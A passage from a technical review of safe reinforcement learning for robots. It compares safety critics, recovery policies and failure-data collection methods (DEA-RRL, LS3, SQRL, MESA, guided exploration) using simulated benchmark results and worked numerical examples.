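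For example, the heavy cart cannot stop in time once it is six steps or fewer from the wall. Suppose a cart that brakes too late still takes up to eight steps to hit the wall, so H = 8, and let γ = 0.8. The lowest achievable risk in a dead end is then at least 0.8⁷, or 0.210. Seven steps from the wall, the cart can still brake in time, so braking has a risk of 0. If it drives on, it enters a dead end, so driving on has a risk of at least 0.8 × 0.210 = 0.168. The threshold γ^H is also 0.168, so the rule blocks driving on and the recovery policy brakes.

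The guarantee requires a perfect critic and an environment without randomness. It is also more sensitive to errors in the critic when dead ends are long. With γ = 0.8 and H = 20, the threshold is only 0.012, so a tiny error could block a safe action or allow a fatal one. With γ = 0.95, the threshold would be 0.36. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the thresholds in their experiments to give the competing methods similar safety, so the results do not directly test the γ^H rule.

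### Estimating the lowest risk from recorded actions

Computing the lowest achievable risk recursively requires the risk of the lowest-risk action in the next state. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, warn against taking the minimum over all possible actions when the dataset is fixed, because this can select out-of-distribution actions whose risk the critic severely underestimates.

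DEA-RRL avoids the problem with expectile regression, which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, used to estimate the value of the best recorded action. An expectile is a lopsided average. The ordinary mean is the value with the smallest total squared distance from a set of numbers, and an expectile gives distances on one side more weight. Kostrikov and colleagues put more weight on values above the estimate, which moves it towards the highest reward. For risk, the extra weight has to go on values below it. Zheng and colleagues write this reversed loss as

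L(u) = |τ − 1(u > 0)| · u², with u = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the estimated lowest risk in state s, and 1(u > 0) equals 1 if the recorded action is riskier than that estimate and 0 otherwise. With τ at 0.9, riskier actions get a weight of 0.1 and safer ones a weight of 0.9.

Suppose the dataset contains three actions in some state, equally often, with risks of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. With τ = 0.5 the estimate is their mean, 0.5. It drops to 0.21 with τ = 0.9 and to 0.11 with τ = 0.99, close to the risk of the safest recorded action. If the network output 0.02 for a fourth action outside the dataset, a minimum over all actions would return 0.02, but the expectile would not change because its loss includes only recorded actions.

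The algorithm then uses V(s′) as the future risk in the recursion for Q(s,a) and trains Q with ordinary squared error. Kostrikov and colleagues explain that V and Q need separate treatment because a lopsided average over outcomes as well as actions would favor actions that sometimes turn out well by luck. If a reckless turn misses an obstacle one time in ten, the critic should take all ten outcomes into account, and ordinary averaging in the Q step ensures that it does.

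With this recursion, the critic can learn a safe route from recordings that all end in crashes, but only if some recording includes a turn in the right place. Suppose that in one recording the agent drives at an obstacle and hits it. In another, it passes through the same spot, turns away and crashes somewhere else 60 steps later. With γ at 0.8, the later crash adds almost nothing to the risk of turning away, so the critic learns that turning away was the right choice.

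If no recording shows an escape from a state, V(s) can only be as low as the risk of the least risky recorded action, and the critic may rate an escapable state as a dead end. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the recovery policy choose actions outside the dataset, reasoning that an unknown action is better than a certain crash. A version restricted to recorded actions was unsafe. Shithil and Liu instead trained their recovery policy to stay close to the recorded actions. Imitation makes sense for their data, which consist of successful escapes by human operators, but much less sense when most of the recordings end in a collision.

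After pretraining, DEA-RRL freezes the critic and the recovery policy, while Recovery RL keeps updating both. Freezing them gives the task policy a stable environment to learn in, but the critic then learns nothing from the violations it fails to prevent.

### Results in Safety Gym

Zhang and colleagues tested DEA-RRL in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach a target while avoiding unsafe areas. Two of their five environments are simple. The other three have more unsafe areas and use a point-like robot (PointGoal1), a car (CarGoal1) or a four-legged robot (DoggoGoal1). The researchers made all five harder than usual by ending each episode at the first violation.

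They compared DEA-RRL with Recovery RL, unconstrained SAC and worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), which learns from scratch with a penalty based on the worst part of the range of predicted costs. These are the numbers of violations during online training:

| Environment | SAC | WCSAC | Recovery RL | DEA-RRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | 1,642 | 1,453 | 311 | 119 |
| DynamicEnv | 3,330 | 1,451 | 92 | 86 |
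| PointGoal1 | 12,375 | 5,739 | 408 | 236 |
| CarGoal1 | 14,850 | 6,199 | 1,006 | 786 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 31,450 | 10,825 | 546 | 706 |

After training, each policy ran for 500 test episodes. The next table gives the average return (total reward per episode) and, in brackets, the share of episodes that ended in a violation.

| Environment | SAC | WCSAC | Recovery RL | DEA-RRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
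| StaticEnv | 2.8 (4%) | 2.9 (1%) | 2.8 (4%) | 2.9 (2%) |
| DynamicEnv | 17.4 (52%) | 19.0 (7%) | 7.5 (0%) | 20.8 (2%) |
| PointGoal1 | 12.6 (75%) | 7.8 (6%) | 1.2 (8%) | 14.1 (4%) |
| CarGoal1 | 16.7 (73%) | 18.7 (4%) | 1.8 (4%) | 15.4 (9%) |
| DoggoGoal1 | 17.0 (91%) | 1.1 (1%) | 7.0 (22%) | 7.0 (5%) |

DEA-RRL's largest advantage over Recovery RL is its higher return. In PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, the Recovery RL agent barely learned its task, and the training curves show its recovery policy intervening far more often. This fits the argument that a critic evaluating an untrained task policy blocks too many actions.

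In CarGoal1, WCSAC finished with a higher return than DEA-RRL and fewer violations per test episode, so DEA-RRL's only advantage there was safer training. DoggoGoal1 is the one environment where DEA-RRL had more training violations than Recovery RL. DEA-RRL matched Recovery RL's return there and its final policy was much safer, but its return was less than half that of unconstrained SAC. Zhang and colleagues explain that the recovery policy's interventions make this environment harder to explore, so learning takes longer.

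### Counting the violations in the dataset

These counts exclude the violations in the offline dataset, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how many there were. If the dataset held two million transitions after filtering, and the filter kept at most 100 for each violation, the dataset contained at least 20,000 violations. That is over three times as many as WCSAC had in PointGoal1 while learning from scratch. Adding them to the 236 counted for DEA-RRL in PointGoal1 would bring its total to at least 20,236.

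This is an inference, and it depends on when the researchers applied the filter. If they collected two million transitions and then filtered them, the number of violations could be much lower. In StaticEnv, the SAC agent had 1,642 violations in its whole training run, enough for at most 164,200 filtered transitions. Getting a million filtered transitions would have taken more than six such runs, which suggests that the two million may be the size before filtering. In PointGoal1, however, a buffer from a run like the SAC baseline's could hold up to 12,375 violations, about twice WCSAC's total, before counting any from the random agent. DEA-RRL could therefore have the higher total in PointGoal1 whether the two million is the size before or after filtering.

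Offline methods often do not specify this number. Zheng et al. and *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) both start from an existing dataset of safe and unsafe trajectories.

One argument for DEA-RRL is that a team can collect the dataset once and use it for many tasks. If collecting it caused 20,000 violations, and every later task avoided as many violations as PointGoal1 did compared with WCSAC (5,503), the violations avoided would offset those from collection by the fourth task. This would take two tasks at the reduction seen in DoggoGoal1 and fifteen at the reduction seen in StaticEnv. These figures assume that the critic works as well on later tasks as on the first.

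Zhang and colleagues tested a weaker form of reuse by attaching the pretrained critic and recovery policy, without further training, to policies already learned by SAC and by Kostrikov and colleagues' implicit Q-learning. In PointGoal1, the share of SAC episodes with a violation fell from 75% to 0%, and returns fell from 12.6 to 10.6. For implicit Q-learning, the share fell from 76% to 4%, and returns fell from 12.7 to 9.9. With Recovery RL's pretrained critic and recovery policy, returns fell to 5.5 for SAC and 3.7 for implicit Q-learning.

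The researchers call the loss of return slight, which is fair for PointGoal1 but not for CarGoal1, where SAC's return halved. In DoggoGoal1, the combination of SAC and DEA-RRL achieved a return of 13.3 with violations in only 0.2% of episodes. That is almost twice the return of the policy that learned under DEA-RRL's protection from the start, but the SAC policy had learned without protection and committed 31,450 violations in the process.

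The critic can evidently protect policies it was not trained alongside. But these policies all had the same task and environment, and half of the critic's data came from SAC, so the dataset probably already contained failures like those of the SAC policy. The test gives little evidence of how the critic would perform on a new task that takes the robot to places or speeds missing from the data.

Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, come closer to testing that. They first trained a safety policy and its critics in simulation, without goals, for 2 million steps on a cart that balances a pole and 2.5 million on a drone. They then froze the safety policy and used it to protect a new agent that was learning to reach positions throughout the workspace. The worst runs had 27 mistakes with the cart and 7 with the drone, and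 some runs had none.

The outcome depended heavily on pretraining. One of the cart's four safety policies allowed no mistakes in three runs, while the worst allowed more than 25. Every mistake with the cart happened after the safety policy had taken over. Before a typical failure, the critics' estimates differed sharply, which Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues take as a sign of too little training in those states. Protection also made some goals harder to reach, and the cart's success rate was about 70% with it and 98% without it. So one pretrained critic can serve many goals, but only where its data cover the states that those goals lead to, and a replay buffer from an agent with a single task might not cover them.

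The other defence is that simulated collisions harm nobody. That is true of every violation in these experiments, including the 12,375 that SAC caused in PointGoal1, so by this reasoning DEA-RRL's low count during training does not matter either. The counts are useful only as a guide to what would happen on a real robot, and few real robots could withstand 20,000 collisions. The SAC half of the data might do the most damage, since *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warns that consistently following a bad policy can be more harmful than taking random actions. DEA-RRL is therefore most attractive if a team can gather the failures in simulation and then use the critic on a real robot, which Zhang and colleagues did not try.

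## A direct comparison of hand-designed and learned data collection

Quessy, Richardson and East compared scripted data with learned data in one simulated task with one learning algorithm, a comparison missing from the Recovery RL and DEA-RRL experiments. They first submitted their paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, to the 2023 ICML machine learning conference and posted it in January 2025. Scripted data led to faster learning at first, while learned data gave the agent a broader estimate of where it could safely go. But the recordings of successful behaviour changed along with the recordings of violations, so these differences can't be attributed to the violation data alone.

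### Planning inside a safe set

Quessy and colleagues build on *LS3*, a method by Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021). The agent plans a few steps ahead and limits where it explores with a safe set instead of the kind of safety critic described so far. The safe set contains the states from which the agent has completed the task before. From any of these states, it can avoid a violation by finishing the task the same way again.

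Wilcox and colleagues train several neural networks on offline data. One predicts how the agent moves, and one estimates whether a state belongs to the safe set. A constraint classifier estimates whether a state is itself a violation, and a value function estimates future reward. In their navigation task, each time step then goes as follows:

1. The planner generates 1,000 sequences of five actions and simulates each one 20 times with the learned model of movement.
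2. It heavily penalises any sequence that probably passes through a violation or ends outside the safe set.
3. It ranks the sequences by predicted reward, generates new ones similar to the best, and repeats this for five rounds.
4. The agent carries out the first action of the winning sequence and plans again.

A sequence initially counts as ending in the safe set if the classifier outputs at least 0.8 for its last state. If no sequence qualifies, the planner multiplies this threshold by 0.8 and tries again. The networks retrain after every ten episodes, so the safe set grows when the agent succeeds from new places.

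Unlike a safety critic, the constraint classifier evaluates one state at a time, and the planner looks five steps ahead. The classifier still needs recorded violations as training data.

The agent completed the navigation task in 98.8% of training episodes with the safe set and 81.8% without it. The safe set also lowered the violation rate from 1.9% to 0.5%.

### Three sets of demonstrations

The comparison by Quessy and colleagues uses a task called SimplePointBot, in which a point has to reach a goal on a flat map without touching an obstacle. The agent receives the point's state directly instead of a camera image. Each condition has 200 demonstrations, half of which reach the goal and half of which violate the constraint:

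| Condition | 100 goal-reaching demonstrations | 100 violating demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| All scripted | Hand-designed controller | Hand-designed controller |
| Mixed | Learned policy | Hand-designed controller |
| All learned | Skills learned without a task reward | Skills learned without a task reward |

The scripts are nearly identical to the ones Wilcox and colleagues wrote for their navigation task. Their goal-reaching script moves the point north for 20 steps, east for 40, and then straight to the goal, a long detour that clears the obstacle by a wide margin. Their violation script, like Recovery RL's, starts at a random position. It moves in a random direction for 15 steps and then heads for the obstacle.

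The script for violating recordings produces much more variety than the script for successful ones. Every successful recording follows the same path, apart from some random noise in the movement. The violating recordings start all over the map and reach the obstacle from many sides.

### Learning skills instead of writing scripts

For the all-learned condition, Quessy and colleagues used state marginal matching, a method for learning to explore. Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, train a policy to visit states in chosen proportions. Without prior knowledge of the task, the target is to visit all states equally often. A single policy may struggle to cover a large space, so one version of the method trains several policies, or skills, that divide the space between them. Skill z receives this reward in state s:

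r(s) = log p\*(s) − log ρ(s) + log p(z|s) − log p(z)

Here p\*(s) is how often the skills should visit the state, and ρ(s) is how often skill z visits it now. The third term uses p(z|s), the probability that skill z is acting, given only the state. This term rewards a skill for visiting states that the other skills do not. The last term encourages the agent to use all the skills.

Suppose the map has 100 cells, the target is to spend 1% of the time in each, and there are four equally common skills. If a skill spends 10% of its time in a cell that all four visit equally, the first two terms add up to −2.3 and the last two cancel out, so the reward is −2.3. If it spends 0.1% of its time in a cell that no other skill visits, the first two terms add up to 2.3 and the last two to 1.4, so the reward is 3.7. The skill therefore moves towards the second cell. As it visits that cell more often, the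 reward there falls, and other cells become more rewarding by comparison.

Quessy and colleagues trained four skills for 4 million steps and started them from random states to collect violations. Exploration alone was not enough, so they had to add a penalty for violations and a bonus for reaching the goal, which meant the skills relied partly on a task reward. As with a script, someone had to specify the goal and provide a way of detecting violations throughout training, but no one had to design the route.

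It is strange to penalize a policy for violations when it has to supply 100 of them. Random starting states probably help by putting the point in positions that the skills handle badly. Changing the target p\*(s) would be a more direct approach. Lee and colleagues suggest that a roboticist could give dangerous states a low target to keep the agent away from them. Someone collecting failures could instead give a high target to the states next to obstacles.

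### Faster at first or broader later

The agent trained on scripted data earned higher returns early in online learning, but after 50 online episodes, data from the learned policies had produced a broader safe set and value function. Quessy and colleagues attribute this to the diversity of the data: the scripts show a competent way to do the task, which the agent can use immediately, while the learned policies visit more of the map. They conclude that data collection for safe exploration has to balance diversity against optimality.

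Research on offline RL supports the general idea. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) points out that a deterministic script pairs each state with only one action, so the data contain nothing about other actions. Random behaviour covers many actions, but only in the states it happens to reach. The paper concludes that neither is suitable for collecting an offline dataset. In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (2022), Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues collected data through exploration without a reward, then added the task's reward labels. Ordinary RL algorithms trained on this data matched or outperformed algorithms designed for offline learning. These results concern reward, and it is less clear that they carry over to safety.

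Learned data can also lack diversity. Zhang and colleagues' SAC agent, for example, produced failures that resembled one another. The skills have an advantage over that agent because their reward favors spreading out, but Quessy and colleagues did not measure the diversity of their datasets.

It is also uncertain whether a broader safe set is better. In Wilcox and colleagues' version of the task, the point has no momentum, so nearly every position outside the obstacle is safe and a broader set is usually more accurate. A heavy vehicle would have states around each obstacle from which it could not avoid a collision, and a safe set that included these states would be dangerous. Quessy and colleagues tried to learn skills for a second task, SimpleVelocityBot, which would have been a harder test, but the skill learning failed. That failure also weakens their case that learned collection will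 scale to tasks too complex for scripts.

### How many demonstrations the agent needs

In separate experiments with 64-by-64-pixel images, Quessy and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations. The agent failed to learn SimplePointBot with fewer than 125 demonstrations, and it failed to learn the Bottleneck task with fewer than 50. It failed on SimpleVelocityBot with every number they tried.

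These thresholds probably depend on details of the set-up. Wilcox and colleagues also used images, and got their 98.8% success rate with only 50 successful and 50 violating recordings. Quessy and colleagues focus on tasks whose goals cover a larger area, which may partly explain the difference.

Quessy and colleagues propose "optimistic forgetting" to reduce the number of demonstrations the agent needs. The agent discards failed online episodes instead of training on them. With this change, 25 demonstrations were enough for SimplePointBot and 125 for SimpleVelocityBot.

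The way Wilcox and colleagues train the safe set suggests why forgetting helps. Their classifier learns to separate states on successful trajectories from states on unsuccessful ones. When the agent fails, even the states near its starting point receive a negative label, although it could have succeeded from there. Suppose 125 successful recordings pass through a state and the agent then passes through it and fails 25 times. About 83% of the state's labels are positive, which is above the initial threshold of 0.8. With 25 successful recordings and the same 25 failures, only half are positive. The state then drops out of the safe set, which leaves the planner with fewer acceptable plans and makes further failures more likely. Discarding the failures keeps all the labels positive.

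Wilcox and colleagues also reduce this problem by giving a state partial credit if the next state on the trajectory is in the safe set. But in their navigation task, each step back from the safe set multiplies the credit by 0.3, so a state two steps away gets only 0.09.

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* describes how severe penalties for failures early in training lead agents to overestimate risk and stop exploring. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem in agents that start online learning with a policy and critics trained offline. In one simulated task, such an agent stayed far below the permitted cost, but it earned little reward and did worse than an agent that started from scratch. The offline training was deliberately pessimistic, so the cost critic gave high estimates to unfamiliar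 actions and low estimates to familiar ones, most of which had been safe. This discouraged the agent from trying new actions.

Chen and colleagues keep all the data and correct the critics by retraining them on the same offline dataset, without the pessimism, before online learning begins. The new estimates for unfamiliar actions tend to be too optimistic, which Chen and colleagues consider useful early on because it encourages exploration. However, their agents are allowed to incur some cost in every episode (up to 20 in the task above), and optimism is much harder to justify when a single violation can break the robot.

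Optimistic forgetting also risks the kind of relapse that Lipton and colleagues observed. The demonstrated violations remain available, but if the constraint classifier also loses the failed episodes, it cannot learn from a kind of collision that the demonstrations missed, and the agent may repeat it. A safer version would hide failed episodes from the safe-set classifier but keep any violations in them for the constraint classifier. Quessy and colleagues report no violation counts, so we don't know whether forgetting increased violations in their experiments.

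### What the comparison says about violations

The all-scripted and mixed conditions use the same kind of violating data, so any difference between their results comes from the goal-reaching demonstrations. Only a comparison of the mixed and all-learned conditions could show whether the source of the violations matters. But the goal-reaching demonstrations also change between these two conditions, from a learned policy to skills, so the design cannot separate the two effects.

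The goal-reaching demonstrations are the more likely cause, for two reasons. First, Quessy and colleagues, like Wilcox and colleagues, train the value function only on goal-reaching demonstrations and online data. Violating demonstrations cannot affect the value function directly, so its greater breadth is weak evidence about them. Second, the violation script already covers much of the map, so the scripts differ from learned behaviour mainly in how they reach the goal.

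The violating demonstrations could have affected the safe set, because the classifier treats every state on an unsuccessful trajectory as a negative example. When a script wanders for 15 steps and then crosses open space to hit the obstacle, many harmless positions are labeled negative. Recordings that start close to the obstacle include fewer of these positions. Learned violations could therefore produce a broader safe set just because they are shorter, even if their collisions are no more varied.

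Returns are also a poor measure of safety. In Wilcox and colleagues' tasks, the agent loses one point for every step it spends outside the goal, and a violation freezes it in place until the episode ends. In the navigation task, an agent that crashes and one that never arrives therefore both score −100. In a harder block-pushing task, LS3 had better returns than a version of Recovery RL but about twice the violation rate. LS3 succeeded in 65% of training episodes with a violation rate of 10.7%, while the version of Recovery RL succeeded in 47% with a rate of 5.4%. Wilcox and colleagues explain that the less successful agents spent less time near the places where violations happen.

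The number of violations caused by collecting the data is also missing. If each episode lasts 100 steps, as in Wilcox and colleagues' navigation task, 4 million steps of skill learning amount to 40,000 episodes. If 1% of these ended in a violation, skill learning would cause 400 violations to produce a dataset containing 100. The scripts need no training, so they cause few violations beyond those they record.

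None of this matters in a toy simulation, but a robot that acts ten times a second would need 111 hours of continuous operation to take 4 million steps, and researchers who train skills for real robots try to prevent failures during that time. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) constrains skill learning on a physical robot because some skills, such as falling, can damage it. *SLAC* (2025) learns skills in simulation before using them on a real robot, and it penalises collisions, excessive force and abrupt changes of action. These precautions make the skills less useful for collecting violations. They also don't always work during learning. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues note that an earlier method for discovering safe skills does not enforce safety while the agent explores.

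### Separating source, diversity and quantity

Some experiments on other problems have separated two of these factors. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFailAtlas*, recorded successes and failures of a robot policy in simulated manipulation tasks and trained a model to estimate how much of a task the robot had completed. They first kept the number of recordings fixed while spreading them over more tasks, then let the number grow with the tasks. The errors below are on a scale from 0 to 1:

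| Tasks in training data | Recordings | Error on all 50 tasks | Error on the 10 tasks in every dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,739 | 0.176 | 0.120 |
| 25 | 4,739 | 0.155 | 0.131 |
| 50 | 4,739 | 0.126 | 0.139 |
| 25 | 11,865 | 0.137 | 0.114 |
| 50 | 23,608 | 0.096 | 0.109 |

Spreading a fixed number of recordings across more tasks reduced the model's overall error but made it worse at the ten original tasks, because it had fewer examples of each. Adding recordings along with tasks improved both. A safety critic could face the same trade-off if covering more types of collision left fewer examples of the most common type. But the model predicts progress, not risk, so this remains to be tested.

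More data also does not always add variety. *Fail2Progress* (2025) generates training data aimed at the failures a robot has already had. Its small and large ordinary datasets each matched 83% of the relevant relations between objects in those failures, had almost the same spread of actions, and led to poor performance. The targeted dataset matched 96%, had a wider spread of actions, and led to better performance.

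A similar experiment for violations would use the same goal-reaching demonstrations in every run. Researchers would collect a large pool of violations from scripts and another from learned skills, then sort both by the place, direction and speed of the collision, much as Huck and colleagues sorted their factory collisions. They could then draw sets of 25, 100 and 400 violations from each pool, once with only a few kinds of collision and once with many. Training ten times on each of the 12 resulting datasets would take 120 runs, which is feasible in a task as small as SimplePointBot. All the recordings should be the same length, so that differences in how much open space they cross do not affect the safe set.

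If varied scripts did as well as equally varied skills, a team could add more randomness to its scripts and skip the 4 million steps. If skills still did better, something else about learned failures would have to explain the advantage, such as the actions leading up to the collision.

Tools for measuring diversity exist. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures the quality of a dataset's trajectories separately from its coverage of states and actions. Across 150 datasets, both measures were clearly related to how well offline algorithms performed. *Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (2026) introduces a measure for robot demonstrations that correlated strongly with the success of the trained policies (0.74 to 1.00, depending on the task). None of these measures was designed to predict safety, and a dataset could score well on all of them while containing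 only one kind of collision, so they would have to be applied to the violating recordings alone.

The test failures should come from the policy that the critic will protect, since neither data source is guaranteed to resemble it. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a critic trained on data from a cautious safety policy in a task with a bag on a table. The critic learned how well that policy could avoid failure, but its training data rarely included actions such as dragging the bag, which it would have to evaluate once a task policy was in control. More data from the same cautious policy would not have filled that gap. Researchers running the comparison would then report, for each dataset, how many of the test failures the critic predicted, how many violations occurred during online learning, and how many occurred while collecting the data, including any during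 skill training.

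## Collecting failures in a simulator or practice task before transfer

A team can let an agent fail where failure does little damage, train the safety critic there, and then use the critic in a task where failure could do serious damage. Srinivasan and colleagues compare this to children, who start learning in places where accidents do little harm. They suggest settings such as a simulator, a slow-moving robot, or a room where a person is present. A simulated fall uses only computing time, so the agent can fall thousands of times. But the critic then learns how the simulated robot fails, so it protects a real robot only to the extent that the two fail in the same ways.

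### Pretraining and filtering in SQRL

SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), a method from Srinivasan and colleagues, pretrains the agent on a practice task where it may fail, then fine-tunes it on the target task. Both tasks have the same states, actions and yes-or-no test for failure, but they may differ in reward and in dynamics, meaning how the robot and its surroundings respond to actions. Thananjeyan and colleagues later used SQRL as a baseline for Recovery RL.

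During pretraining, a SAC agent learns the practice task while the critic trains on a small buffer of recent episodes in which it filtered the agent's actions. In this phase the filter favours actions whose estimated risk is just below the threshold, so the agent spends time near the boundary between safe and unsafe actions. If the critic underestimates the risk there, the agent soon fails, and the critic can learn from the failure.

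During fine-tuning, the filter works as follows at each time step:

1. The algorithm samples several actions from the task policy.
2. The critic estimates the risk of each, and the algorithm discards those above the threshold.
3. The algorithm picks one of the remaining actions at random, favouring those the policy considers more likely.
4. If no action remains, it picks the one with the lowest estimated risk.

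SQRL has no separate recovery policy, so it can only choose among actions sampled from the task policy. If all of them are dangerous, it picks the least dangerous one. In the experiments, these actions typically steadied the robot but limited the reward it could earn in the rest of the episode.

Fine-tuning also adds a term to the policy's objective, ν · (ε − Q(s,a)), where ε is the risk threshold and ν is an automatically adjusted weight. This term encourages the policy to propose actions that will pass the filter. The researchers choose ε and the discount factor γ during pretraining, because tuning them on the target task would cause the failures they want to avoid. Their default settings, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.7, give six steps' warning of an inevitable failure.

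### Failure rates on three target tasks

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL only in simulation. In the first environment, a point that moves with random noise has to reach a goal on the far side of two lava pits, either by crossing a narrow bridge between them or by taking a longer, safer route around them. SQRL fell into a pit in 1% of fine-tuning episodes. In a separate test, the agent took the long route with a threshold of 0.05 and the bridge with a threshold of 0.2, so the threshold controlled how much risk it accepted.

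The second environment simulates Minitaur, a small four-legged robot. The robot practised walking at 0.3 metres per second and then had to learn to walk at 0.4. SQRL fell about 5% of the time during fine-tuning, while a SAC agent with the same pretraining but no safety critic fell about three times as often. If the 5% is a share of episodes, the robot would have fallen at least 50 times, since fine-tuning lasted 500,000 steps in episodes of at most 500.

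In the third environment, a simulated five-fingered hand rotates a cube. The practice task used quarter turns, and the target task added another eighth of a turn. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any competing method, but SAC without a safety critic became better at the task. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that the safety critic can be too cautious. They plot the drops but don't state a rate.

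They also compared Minitaur runs with and without online training of the critic. With online training, the robot fell less often on average during pretraining and earned much more reward during fine-tuning, which they attribute to a less pessimistic critic. They give no numbers, and for fine-tuning they describe only the reward, so it is unclear how many falls online training prevents on the target task.

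The researchers also prove that SQRL keeps the discounted probability of failure below the threshold throughout fine-tuning, but the proof needs strong assumptions. The critic must be exact, and the pretraining data must cover every state and action that comes up during fine-tuning. Every safe state must also have an action that can lead to another safe state, which rules out dead ends if the environment has no randomness. The researchers do not list it as an assumption, but the target task must also have the same dynamics as the practice task, because the critic estimates risk under the practice task's dynamics. In their main test of a change in dynamics, they raised the friction of Minitaur's feet by 25%, a mild change that may even have made walking easier.

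### Transferring a guide policy

In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (ECAI 2023), Yang, Simão and colleagues at Delft University of Technology and Radboud University transfer a safe policy instead of a critic. They first train a "safe guide" in a controlled environment that signals unsafe events but has no task reward. The guide earns reward for moving as far as possible at each step, while a constraint limits its unsafe events. A guide trained without the movement reward was also safe, but it explored a smaller area, and the student policies it helped train took longer to learn.

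A new policy, the student, then learns the target task. Its reward is

r′ = r + β · log π_guide(a|s)

Here r is the task reward, and π_guide(a|s) is the probability that the guide would choose the student's action. The penalty is larger for actions the guide is less likely to choose. The logarithm is −0.7 for an action the guide would choose half the time and −4.6 for one it would choose one time in a hundred. The weight β rises while the student is unsafe and falls once it becomes safe, which lets the student depart from the guide as it improves.

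The guide can also take control directly. The student starts each episode, and the guide takes over after the first unsafe event for the rest of the episode. This rule cannot prevent that first event, so it would not suit a robot that a single collision could break. It does fit Yang and colleagues' definition of safety, which allows a few unsafe events per episode as long as the expected total stays below a limit.

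The experiments used three Safety Gym tasks, with ten runs of each method. The simplest task had one fixed hazard, and the hardest had eight hazards and a vase whose positions changed in every episode. The guide-based method stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all three. Only one other method did the same, and it relied on an expert policy already trained for the target task. Agents that started from a pretrained policy and adapted it directly did not stay safe. Yang and colleagues plot costs and returns but do not report the number of unsafe events.

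The guide's control mattered most early in training. When the student chose all the actions, it broke the limit at first but eventually became safe. When the guide chose all of them, data collection was safe, but the student never learned a policy that was both safe and optimal. A third version, which gradually reduced how often the guide acted, was unsafe in the two harder tasks.

These results don't count the guide's own training, though many tasks could share one guide, just as they could share DEA-RRL's dataset. Yang and colleagues also prove that a guide that is safe in the controlled environment will be safe in the target task, assuming each policy has the same expected cost in both. That assumption held in their experiments because the controlled environment was the same simulation with the goal removed. The results therefore show that safety knowledge can transfer to a new goal, but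 not whether it can transfer to a new robot or floor.

### How much new failure data MESA needs

*MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna et al., 2021) allows the dynamics to change. It assumes that the same states are unsafe everywhere, but that the actions leading to them may differ. For example, a robot should never hit its head on the floor, but one with a dead motor falls differently from a healthy one. The paper proposes learning from the accident logs of earlier robots.

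MESA uses meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly. Let ψ stand for the critic's parameters and Lᵢ(ψ) for its error on data from environment i. Ordinary training on all the data would minimise the sum of these errors. MESA instead minimises

Σᵢ Lᵢ(ψ − α · ∇Lᵢ(ψ))

The expression in brackets is the critic after one small correction of size α, based on data from environment i. The method therefore looks for a starting point from which one correction produces a good critic. It then adapts the critic to a small dataset from the new environment, trains a recovery policy on the same dataset, and continues as Recovery RL does.

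The small dataset still has to contain violations:

| Simulated environment | Training datasets | Violations in each | Violations in the new environment's dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 20–25 | 680 in 10,000 transitions | 15 in about 100 |
| Navigation 2 | 20–25 | 1,200 in 10,000 | 36 in about 200 |
| Cartpole with a longer pole | 20 | about 4,500 in 20,000 | 200 in 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah with a disabled joint | 4 | about 14,000 in 400,000 | 2,400 in 40,000 |
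| Ant with a disabled joint | 3 | about 113,000 in 400,000 | 11,200 in 40,000 |

MESA cut violations during online training by up to half. The benefit was largest for HalfCheetah and Ant, two simulated running robots. In the navigation tasks, a critic trained on all the data without meta-learning did nearly as well, probably because the dynamics hardly affected which behaviour was safe.

For HalfCheetah, Luo and colleagues also tried smaller datasets from the new environment. A quarter of the data, 10,000 transitions from ten episodes, was enough, but an eighth was not. At the dataset's average rate, that quarter contains about 600 violations. These would come from far fewer separate falls, because recording continued after a violation and a robot lying on its head can violate the constraint for many steps. Adaptation reduces the number of failures needed on a new robot, but the damaged robot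 that the critic is meant to protect would still have to move at random for ten episodes with nothing to stop it hitting its head.

### What a critic gets wrong when the simulator is wrong

Even a critic that is perfectly accurate in its simulator can intervene too late in the real world. With γ at 0.9, the heavy cart's recovery policy takes control eleven steps from the wall, which is early enough in simulation. If the real floor is slippery and the cart needs thirteen steps to stop, it can no longer avoid the wall.

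If the real floor has more grip than the simulated one, the critic intervenes too early. This mistake is safer than underestimating the danger but harder to correct, because the filter blocks the actions that would reveal it. Online training would correct an underestimate much sooner, but only after a real crash.

The constraint can also change between the practice task and the real one. For example, a critic trained on dropped objects gives no warning when a robot squeezes a glass too hard. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, warns that a policy can place objects as accurately on a real robot as in simulation while exceeding force limits, or keep succeeding while its safety interventions come too late. So task success after transfer is poor evidence that the critic has transferred.

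The usual remedy is domain randomization, which trains the agent in many versions of the simulator with different friction, masses and other properties. But the constraint then applies to the average cost over all versions. Suppose the expected cost is 0 in nine versions and 20 in the tenth. The average is 2, which satisfies a limit of 5, but a real robot that resembles the tenth version would have an expected cost of 20.

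A bound proved by As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, shows what determines the size of the gap:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) · D

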